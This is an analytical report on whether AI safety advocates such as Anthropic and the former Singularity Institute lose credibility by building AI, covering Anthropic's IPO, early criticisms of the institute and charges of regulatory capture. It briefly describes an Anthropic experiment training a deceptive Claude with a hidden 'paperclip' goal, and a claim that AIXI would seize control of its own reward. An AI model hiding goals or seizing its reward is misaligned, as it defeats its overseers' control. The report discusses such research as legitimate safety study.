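# Whether AI safety advocates lose credibility by building AI themselves

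## Background: credibility and the organisations that both warn and build

Several of the organisations that warn of severe danger from artificial intelligence also build it. The practice goes back to 2000, when the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, set out to create a machine smarter than any human, and it now extends to some of the most valuable companies in the world. People disagree about how building AI affects these organisations' credibility, and about whether any damage spreads to the warning itself. In this report, a "safety-focused developer" is an organisation that gives this warning and also builds advanced AI, while a "non-building advocate" gives the same warning without building advanced AI.

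Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the clearest current example. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In its prospectus, the document required before such a sale, Anthropic wrote that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if people fail to develop and deploy them responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School remarked that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous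 AI while conceding that safety might fall behind.

The prospectus alone is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. Its sentence about existential risk concerns advanced AI in general and does not state that the Claude models now on sale could end the world. American companies also have to tell investors about anything that might hurt their shares. Anthropic's list runs from the loss of key staff to AI systems that cause harm at scale on their own, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the list is unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Amodei's warnings outside the prospectus are stronger evidence, since no law obliged him to make them.

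### Competence, sincerity and independence

Credibility consists of competence, sincerity and independence. A competent speaker knows enough about AI to recognise a danger, a sincere one believes the warning, and an independent one would say the same thing even with nothing to gain from it.

An AI developer's safety arguments can be sincere without being independent, because people readily come to believe what is in their financial interest. Vox raised this worry in July 2023 about Anthropic's view that good safety research required it to raise billions of dollars. The article said that one could find this view "more than a little self-serving", and that self-delusion on the point could do the world great harm.

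Building AI affects the three parts of credibility differently. Few people now doubt that Anthropic can build advanced systems. It took in $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. Skill at building today's systems doesn't amount to skill at foreseeing what their successors will do, but it is a better credential than most speakers have. Anthropic's independence, however, has declined. The company was worth $4.1 billion when Vox visited in 2023 and $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. It has also promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and it must sell AI on an enormous scale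 to pay for that.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. A speaker who warns against his own firm shows some independence. But he risked little by admitting this, and it may well have made readers trust the firm more.

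The best evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from staff, though it is limited to three people from one company. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried his statement with replies from two colleagues who agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the danger at more than 10% within the next decade and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If the warnings were a sales campaign, one would expect executives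 to sound more alarmed in public than in private, and one would not expect Hubinger to admit that his employer lacks such a plan.

### What listeners infer from the building

People who learn that an organisation both warns about AI and builds it commonly reconcile the two facts in one of three ways.

Some outsiders conclude that the organisation could never build what it describes. When a few people without recognised results announce that they will create a superhuman mind, these outsiders class them with inventors of perpetual motion machines. Conduct that gives this impression is called crackpot signalling. Outsiders who doubt the group's competence to carry out its plan also doubt its warning, because the same judgement produced both. The Singularity Institute was open to this charge in a way that a company with Anthropic's sales is not, although a trace of it remains in Mills's description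 of the prospectus as a collision of Wall Street legalese with what some people regard as science fiction.

Others conclude that the organisation does not believe its own warning. They reason that nobody would sell a product they expected to kill everyone. On this view, the warning might be advertising, since a technology powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable to buyers. Or it might be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they regulate, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. WPXI reported that critics question Anthropic's emphasis on catastrophe when the company also presents itself as the logical solution.

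The remaining conclusion is that the organisation believes its own warnings and builds AI anyway. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The television comedy *Saturday Night Live* made the same point in September 2026, when a cast member playing Amodei said the heads of the AI companies all agreed: "We do not condone what we are doing." The joke depends on Amodei being sincere. Another line from the sketch appeared on a protest sign outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

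These conclusions have very different effects on how much weight the warning deserves. How far a warning should move a listener depends on the chance that the speaker would give it if the danger were real, divided by the chance that the speaker would give it if the danger were not. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the danger is 5% likely, which is odds of 1 to 19, and hears a warning from a speaker who is four times as likely to warn when the danger is real. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. A crank who cannot tell real dangers from imaginary ones would warn either way, and so would a salesman who profits from alarm. In both cases the ratio is 1, and the listener stays at 5%.

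Recklessness does not change the ratio. A reckless builder can be as well informed and as frank as anyone, so a listener can fully accept the warning without trusting the builder with the technology. The warning may even be more convincing coming from such a builder. A journalist writing in Fortune (2026) thought that Coxon's confidence, and how quickly Anthropic's head of alignment agreed with him, underscored how serious the situation was. Coxon's message even reached her group chat with reporters who do not cover technology, where a friend who covers arts and culture asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. But she also wanted more information and "receipts" from Coxon, so an insider's conviction did not settle the matter for her.

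The charges of self-interest and recklessness both rest on the observation that the company sells what it warns about, but they differ on whether the company is sincere. If listeners believe testimony like Coxon's, it answers the charge of self-interested alarm but leaves a safety-focused developer open to the charge of recklessness.

### Capability research and safety research

Critics who say that an organisation should not "build AI" usually mean that it should not do capability research, which is work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its motive. Safety research, in the strict sense, is work meant only to make those systems safe. An organisation that did only safety research would face none of the criticism about building AI, but in practice the two kinds of research are hard to keep separate.

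Training a language model from human feedback is the standard example. Hired workers compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from these marks to predict which answers people will like, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The method can teach a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, and also to follow instructions and answer questions well, which is what customers pay for. In 2023, Vox correctly described it as a standard technique for improving AI and making it safer. Under the definition above, it counts as capability research even when a safety team does it to make AI safer.

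Some safety research also depends on capability research. In 2023 Hubinger's team at Anthropic was working on a deliberately deceptive version of Claude. Its stated goal would be to help the user, and its hidden goal would be to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to see whether training from human feedback would remove the deception. Such an experiment needs a model capable of deceiving someone, even though it doesn't improve any product. Anthropic's founding argument is that serious safety work requires frontier models.

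By 2026 the two kinds of work had become even harder to separate. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A more capable model then speeds up both kinds of work. Outsiders will often be unable to tell which kind a given project is, and how far they can rely on the developer's own label depends on the developer's credibility.

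### Chronology

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now campaigns for an international halt to the race towards smarter-than-human AI.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it four years later.
- 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, some months after Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.
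- 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees, Amodei and his sister Daniela among them, founded Anthropic with the stated aim of putting safety first.
- 2023: Musk founded xAI, in the same year that he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months.
- 2024: Ilya Sutskever, until then OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence.

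The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three organisations were still building AI in late 2026. The Korea Times described Anthropic as the first frontier AI company (one at the leading edge of what AI can do) with publicly traded shares. OpenAI had filed preliminary papers in June for its own listing, then postponed it. NPR reported that in the week of Anthropic's market debut in November, OpenAI's Sam Altman called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing.

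The criticisms have changed as the organisations have. In 2000, an outsider could reasonably ask whether a tiny non-profit had any idea how to build a superhuman mind. Critics now have much less reason to ask that of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and much more reason to ask about money and recklessness.

### Whose trust is at stake

AI researchers decide whether to treat the danger as a real technical problem and whether to work on it. They tend to judge a speaker by results, so competence matters most to them.

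Donors kept the Singularity Institute going and still fund much of the work of advocates who don't build AI. Some of these donors have ties to the companies that do. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board, according to Vox.

Officials write the rules that developers must follow, so they have good reason to care about independence. They can also distrust a company for holding to its own limits. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reported that a district court largely sided with the company in August and that a divided appeals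 panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute is over who controls the use of AI, and an official could side with the government while fully accepting the warnings about extinction.

Public opinion matters because officials answer to voters. The public mostly hears the warning second-hand, through news reports and comedy sketches, and has few ways to check whether the people giving it are competent.

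Other safety advocates already accept the warning. They must decide whether to join a safety-focused developer, support it or campaign against it, and they read its statements more closely than other readers do. Mills called the risks in Anthropic's prospectus the wildest in the history of such filings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that the company had mentioned existential risk only briefly in the same document, had tried to sound as much as possible like a normal business, and had played the danger down "quite a lot".

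## The Singularity Institute and the charge of being cranks

In 2011 the Singularity Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, had few publications, and was laying the groundwork to build a mind far more intelligent than any person. It also believed that anyone who built such a mind without special care would probably wipe out humanity.

### How the plan and the warning came together

The institute planned to build AI from the start. A year after its founding, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) proposed a theory of safety, in which a superhuman AI would be designed so that its goals were reliably good for humanity. The work is about 280 pages long, including a 46-page glossary, and it carried praise from two outsiders. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation*, thought it began to fill a great blank in the picture of humanity's future. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, called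 it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, though nine years later he published one of the sharpest attacks on the institute.

The Singularity Institute based its plan on a warning, which Holden Karnofsky summarised in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded. The argument was that within 20 to 100 years, someone might create an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It would reshape the world to suit some goal, and people would be unable to stop it. What humans value is a tiny part of what a machine could aim at, so unless its makers took great care over its goals, it would essentially wipe us out.

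The institute didn't expect asking everyone to stop building AI to work, because AI offered huge benefits and a competitive edge, which would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. It thought the best remaining hope was for the first superhuman AI to be a Friendly one, which could then also protect humanity from other catastrophes. In notes Karnofsky took at a 2011 interview, the institute's staff described their mission as making sure that somebody built a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one was built.

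The institute built very little. According to the same notes, building an AI was a future project that might cost several million dollars a year. Meanwhile, the staff worked on decision theory and on how a program could repeatedly rewrite its own code without changing its goal. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. He had earlier started a programming language called Flare, then decided it solved the wrong problem.

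The institute came closest to capability research in 2008. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalled that it joined his company, Novamente, in paying for the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. He became the institute's Director of Research, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there, and he gave up the title after the institute dropped the project. He wrote that by 2010 its researchers were doing no practical work on AGI. Critics in those years were therefore reacting to the institute's intentions, since there was no machine to inspect.

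### How one claim taints another

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, Jonah Sinick (2010) argued that the institute was making human extinction harder to discuss. Sinick was a graduate student in pure mathematics who wanted more people to take the danger seriously. He posted as "multifoliaterose" on Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded.

If Yudkowsky says something that a listener does not find credible, the listener thinks less of him and, half-consciously, of whatever else he stands for, including preventing extinction. The reaction is stronger if the claim looks like a bid for status, because people are quick to suspect anyone who seems to want more status than they deserve. People who were never bothered by the claim itself then stay away from the subject too, because they notice its bad reputation among their colleagues and don't want to be associated with it. Sinick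 stressed that this happens whether or not the claims are true.

His example was Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up. Yudkowsky added that he currently knew of nobody else who could take over the project.

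Sinick objected to the self-importance of this remark and did not address the plan to build AI. But the remark makes little sense without the plan. Anyone who repeats a warning can replace the person who first gave it, but a man who leads the one project the planet depends on, and knows of nobody else able to lead it, can hardly avoid concluding that he is among the most important people alive.

Some invented numbers illustrate how crackpot signalling works. A listener thinks the danger is 5% likely and the institute is equally likely to be competent or a crank. A competent institute would sound the alarm with 80% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, while a crank would sound it regardless. The listener should therefore expect a warning with 90% probability if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't, so hearing one raises 5% to about 7%. The listener then hears the meteorite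 remark and judges that a crank is nine times as likely to say such a thing. The chance that the institute is competent drops to 10%, and the probability of a warning becomes 98% if the danger is real and 92% if it isn't. The listener's estimate of the danger falls to 5.3%, almost what it was before the warning, though nobody has argued against the warning itself.

On these assumptions, the listener's estimate cannot fall below 5%. Sinick made the stronger claim that people who had heard of Yudkowsky were less inclined to think about extinction than they had been before. That would require dislike of the speaker to spread to the subject, or a fear of looking foolish, because doubt about the speaker alone would not produce it. His evidence was his impression of the clever people he had met in graduate school.

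Sinick concluded that donating to the Singularity Institute increased the danger of extinction, and he urged donors to withhold money until its staff were more careful about what they said. Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at the institute, thought the staff's remarks had done some harm but that the institute had helped the cause overall. Sinick understood Vassar to mean that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be worth recruiting, though he acknowledged that he might have misunderstood. If he had understood correctly, Vassar was dismissing many of the mathematicians, donors and officials whose help the cause needed.

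That October, Sinick admitted in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that his own campaign had suffered from poor public relations. He had begun posting during the institute's annual conference, when its staff had no time to answer. He had made personal criticisms, and he had announced very low confidence in Yudkowsky's project before giving his reasons. Long conversations with Shulman also convinced him that he had misjudged several of the institute's activities and policies. He now narrowed his doubts to an attempt by a dozen people or fewer to build a Friendly AI on their own. He thought Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy might be highly valuable.

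In February 2014 Sinick added a note to the original post saying that his picture of the institute had been "somewhat unrepresentative" and that his criticisms did not apply to the organisation as it then was. He still thought the concerns had been legitimate, but less important than he had supposed. He withdrew much of his verdict on the institute but kept his account of how an incredible claim does damage.

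### An AI researcher's objections

Goertzel wrote his post after supporters of the institute filled the comments under his description of OpenCog. Several hoped his work would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody. One, who was probably not directly connected with the institute, compared going ahead without complete certainty of safety to committing the Holocaust.

What he called the Scary Idea was the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could do this in the worst case. His complaint was that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument that it was likely. So he assembled one himself from what people around the institute tended to say:

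- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, in a "hard takeoff" that people could hardly hope to stop.
- Unless it began from a provably Friendly design, such a takeoff would probably produce a machine that does not respect our right to exist.

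Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but was much less persuaded by the rest. He noted that human values had changed many times and said they seemed fairly robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before some machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because a highly intelligent system with limited computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable and nobody knew how to define "friendliness" as a goal precisely enough for a proof.

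He shared the ambition to build a superhuman mind, so it did not put him off. He conceded that his approach was somewhat radical and that most of his friends in AGI research were less enthusiastic about it. But he wasn't telling researchers in whole fields that they would kill everybody if they succeeded. He wanted researchers to build simple systems, such as robot maids and video game characters, and study their ethics by experiment. He even claimed that GOLEM, a design of his that needed far too much computing power to run, came closer to provable Friendliness than anything the institute had published.

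To a researcher like Goertzel, then, the institute was building too little. It condemned other people's projects without having a proof or a working system of its own. Goertzel was not neutral, because he had a project to defend and the institute had stopped supporting it. But he also said the institute had been good to him, and he was still one of its advisers when he wrote.

### A donor's objections

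Karnofsky had judged the danger of AI separately from the charity from the start. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off any discussion of them, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. The contamination that Sinick described is therefore not inevitable, since Karnofsky distrusted the institute and still wanted people to discuss its subject.

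In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky said he had little sense of whether the institute had the right team. He wanted to see patents, commercially viable innovations and publications in fields more relevant than philosophy. The mission didn't strictly require any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight ought to be able to turn it into something outsiders would recognise as impressive. He also put some weight on his impression that better-known people mostly ignored the institute's arguments.

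The staff replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals. They were less sure about patents and products, because knowledge useful for building AGI could help someone build an unfriendly one. Karnofsky suggested that they stick to benign areas such as speech recognition and translation.

The institute thought the achievements most likely to clear its name would be dangerous to release, and an outsider cannot tell a group that is hiding dangerous discoveries from one that has none. Its caution made some sense, because research on one problem can advance AI more broadly. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper on machine translation.

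The institute did have some endorsements. Peter Thiel, the investor, had given it $250,000 over the previous year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of its ideas, found none, and became a donor. In an exchange with Karnofsky (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, who had told other developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky. But in 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he had seen no on-the-record statement from Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil agreeing with the institute's specific views. Having watched both speak, he suspected that they disagreed with those views.

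His May 2012 post went much further than the interview. He wrote that the institute had passed up chances to test itself through achievements that outsiders could judge. In his view, its supporters credited themselves with unusual rationality without good evidence, and they tended to blame other people's poor reasoning when an argument failed to persuade. The institute published little for the number of people it employed. It wanted to build a Friendly AI, or at least develop the theory for one, but its core staff seemed to spend their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget.

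Karnofsky also thought the plan was dangerous. He imagined that the institute had finished its AI, written an argument it considered airtight that the machine was Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check it. Even then, he put the chance that switching the AI on would lead to disaster above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and that this plan allowed no testing.

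Karnofsky preferred what he called tools to agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out a route and shows it to the user, who decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would carry out its own plan. He believed that people could run even a very powerful AI as a tool and that the institute had hardly considered this. He concluded that the institute was promoting a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development, and that donors would probably do more for its mission by withholding their money.

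### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the post and generally agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but ones the institute had not yet clearly answered in writing. He had already begun to engage critics in public, for instance in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, which began in January 2012.

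In his full answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he blamed the vagueness on a lack of resources, since writing out hundreds of arguments in precise language takes a lot of work. He described a division of labour with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which warned of the same danger. The Oxford institute contributed academic papers and the credibility of the university's name, while the Singularity Institute was free to try odder things, including a Harry Potter story that attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. He admitted that the Singularity Institute had acquired something of a bad reputation, which a new organisation would not have, but he still thought it would be easier to reform the old one.

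Muehlhauser answered the charge that a Friendly AI might go wrong by saying that not trying to build one would be worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. That argument holds only if someone else will build superhuman AI regardless of what the institute does. It also doesn't show that the institute's team could succeed.

Yudkowsky addressed only tool AI in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a machine that only gives advice may sound safe in English, but becomes much less so once someone tries to specify what counts as good advice. He borrowed an example from a commenter on Karnofsky's post. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine, which aims only to make accurate predictions, answers that he will soon die of it. The patient kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky thought that finding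 such flaws before anyone builds the machine was a job for full-time specialists, and that a tool would need them as much as an agent would.

He answered the charge of neglect by listing eminent people who had thought about AI without concluding that tools were the obvious solution, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field. Other critics, such as Goertzel, had each called the institute silly for overlooking a different solution that they considered obvious. This is a fair reply, because failing to discuss one critic's favourite proposal does not make an organisation incompetent.

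Yudkowsky also mentioned a success with Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of a general AI. According to Yudkowsky, talks with people from the institute had convinced Hutter that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Having an outside expert accept a technical point is close to what Karnofsky had asked for, although this account comes from Yudkowsky rather than Hutter.

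Karnofsky accepted that some of his criticisms lost force if the institute's mission was to reduce the danger by whatever means worked. But he thought a broad mission called for a more impressive team, because donors would have fewer definite results to check. He had enjoyed the essays, the Harry Potter story and the conferences, but did not think they were enough. In the same discussion, Muehlhauser said that a self-improving agent was only one approach under consideration. The institute kept moving away from the original plan. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), its side said that the careful project need not be "in MIRI's basement".

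### How much of the damage came from the plan to build

Anyone who raised the subject would have met some of the disbelief. In January 2013 Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge, argued in the *New York Times* that the possible dangers of machines smarter than people deserved study. He had a distinguished post and was not proposing to build anything. Eyal Dechter (2013), who had spent many months working on an AI algorithm, replied in *Is AI scary?* that he was "not remotely worried". A single blog post proves little, and doubting Price's argument is milder than taking him for a crank. But the institute would probably have struggled to persuade AI researchers even if it had never planned to build AI.

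The institute's manner further damaged its credibility. A recruiting notice, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, described the institute's work as "the world's most important task". In a comment on Sinick's post, a reader who considered himself exceptionally easy to win over wrote that he kept seeing red flags on Less Wrong. The worst, he said, was the recent treatment of Roko, a user who had left the site after what the reader called abuse. Yudkowsky had deleted one of Roko's posts. Another reader said the affair had made him lower his estimate of the institute's chances and seriously consider whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy. Neither reader complained about the institute's plan to build AI, and an advocate who wasn't building AI could have made the same mistakes.

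Other comments in that discussion do reflect the plan. One reader worked through published checklists for identifying cults and remarked that some would say Yudkowsky was trying "to become or create God". Another found it odd that so much of the effort to solve a hard problem centred on one man, when nobody treats open problems in other fields that way.

The theft reflected badly on the institute's management but had nothing to do with the plan. It also doesn't explain the reputation that Sinick and Goertzel described in 2010, since neither of their posts mentions it.

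The institute's secrecy is harder to separate from its plan to build AI. It held back technical knowledge because it feared helping someone else build an unfriendly AI first. An advocate with the same fear who wasn't building AI might also keep dangerous ideas private, but would be less likely to have any, and could point to the warning itself as finished work.

If the institute had given the same warning but never planned to build AI, Karnofsky would still have found its arguments vague, its endorsements weak and its controls against theft poor. Goertzel would still have resented hearing that his life's work might kill everyone. But Karnofsky could not have complained of a gap between the institute's goal of building AI and its daily work, or feared what would happen when it switched the AI on. He would have had no reason to ask whether its staff could coordinate the construction of a superhuman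 mind, and Yudkowsky would have had less reason to think himself irreplaceable.

So the plan seems to have been a secondary cause of the institute's poor reputation. It raised the standard of proof the institute had to meet, and it encouraged the kind of remark Sinick complained about. It mattered a great deal to Karnofsky and hardly at all to Goertzel.

Comparisons don't settle whether planning to build AI hurt the Singularity Institute's credibility. The Future of Humanity Institute gave a similar warning without planning to build and had more academic credibility, but it also had Oxford's name. The Singularity Institute had both softened its plan and changed its leadership before the improvement that Sinick acknowledged in 2014.

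All of this testimony also comes from a small circle. Goertzel was an adviser to the institute, Sinick corresponded with its president, Karnofsky interviewed its staff, and the readers commented on a site that Yudkowsky founded. People who took the institute for cranks at first sight had little reason to write long posts about it, so we know their views mostly from Sinick's recollection of his acquaintances.

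If the institute did taint AI safety, the field grew anyway. *Practically a Book Review*, an essay in the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten* written when GPT-3 was OpenAI's showpiece, says AI safety had grown from the hobbyhorse of "a few weird transhumanists" into a respectable, medium-sized field. By then, OpenAI, DeepMind, Stanford, Cambridge and Berkeley all had safety teams. The field might have grown faster without the meteorite remark and others like it, but nobody can say by how much.

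Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on the safeguards its models require. He evidently does not object to every attempt to build AI by people worried about its dangers, whatever he thought of the Singularity Institute's plan in 2012.

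## The charge of self-interest

The Singularity Institute had nothing to sell, and its critics mostly doubted its competence rather than its motives. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI for tens of billions of dollars a year, so people ask what the companies gain by frightening everyone. Some critics think the warnings advertise the product. Others think the warnings distract from the harm AI does now, or prepare the public for rules that would shut out rivals.

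### Danger as advertising

Unlike a carmaker warning that its brakes might fail, an AI company may benefit from calling its product dangerous, because the ability that would make AI dangerous also makes it valuable. Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also predicting that it will be very capable, and such a system could presumably do ordinary work such as a company's accounts. According to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic's backers hoped for rested almost entirely on what its technology would do in the future.

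Warnings can also make a company look careful. Gioino (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had persuaded corporate buyers that its models were less risky than its competitors'. In her view, engineers, buyers and investors see the company's talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence.

She thought the public reacted differently. By the 1930s airlines were keeping mountains, night flying and maintenance work out of their advertisements because they might remind people of crashes. Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Altman said he thought it was satire. If Anthropic is using fear to win over the public, it is doing it badly. Gallup recently found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought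 AI did more harm than good.

The comparison with airlines is imperfect. A passenger who fears a crash can avoid the risk by not flying, but a firm that buys Claude to write software adds almost nothing to its own risk of extinction. Fear of extinction might therefore turn voters against AI without driving away customers.

Anthropic's share sale is a better test of whether alarm attracts investors. If it does, one would expect the company to sound more alarmed as the sale approached. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported that Amodei had instead softened his message on jobs. He had once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar work, but by August he was calling it a multiplier of output. Altman made a similar change while OpenAI was preparing its own listing. But in September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which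 urged developers to slow down because their systems were advancing faster than the safety controls. So he did not soften every warning, but his change on jobs is hard to explain if frightening people is good for sales.

The companies' treatment of their own staff also counts against the advertising theory. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi, who writes the newsletter thezvi, said that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission. A company that wanted to spread fear would have reason to let them talk, though it might still silence them to control its message. Two Anthropic employees did publicly agree with Jacob Coxon when he resigned.

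### Danger as a distraction

Critics of AI hype, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, object that talk of superintelligence hides what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's writing and art as training data. Public attention is limited, so discussing extinction leaves less time for these complaints.

The argument is strongest when it concerns money. A company would rather discuss a possible catastrophe, which calls for more research, than a lawsuit that could require it to pay. Authors can already sue a company for copying their books, but nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability, a company's duty to pay for harm its products cause. Under product liability, Anthropic's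 costs would rise with the harm Claude caused.

The charge of distraction fits Amodei poorly, though. He has talked about mass unemployment for years, and Anthropic has quarrelled with the Pentagon over surveillance, neither of which is a remote or hypothetical subject. The public also seems to hold both kinds of worry at once. Zvi quoted the pollster David Shor's finding that 80% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within ten years, while 64% said the same of a threat to humanity's survival. These figures can't show what people would have worried about if nobody had mentioned extinction, but they give no sign that one fear has displaced the other.

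### Danger as a route to favourable rules

David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's AI adviser, is the best-known person to accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In May 2025 he said that job loss and AI beyond human control were legitimate worries, but that Amodei hyped them beyond the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his explanation that "there is an agenda here that people should be concerned about". In October 2025 he responded to a blog post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that he also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. In 2023 Yann LeCun, who shared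 the Turing Award for work on deep learning and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of much the same thing.

The charge rests on sound economics. Many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed, so they weigh less on a large company than on a small one. Suppose an outside audit cost $10 million a year. A company with annual sales of $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on it. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026), so the same audit would take less than 0.02% of it. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission, made about Facebook, that a large company has the resources to follow added rules and that a smaller one might find it harder.

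Regulators can also end up protecting the firms they oversee. Townhall's columnist cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier (an airline on the main long-distance routes). He expected an AI agency to recruit its experts from non-profits that Anthropic's investors fund. He thought the rival with the most to lose was Meta, whose freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

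The charge of self-interest could be true even if AI might kill everyone, because Anthropic could still profit from the rules that people adopt in response.

### Baker, Amodei and Sacks

The dispute escalated in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". He took this as a sign that Amodei wanted Anthropic and the government alone to decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called it hubristic and repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

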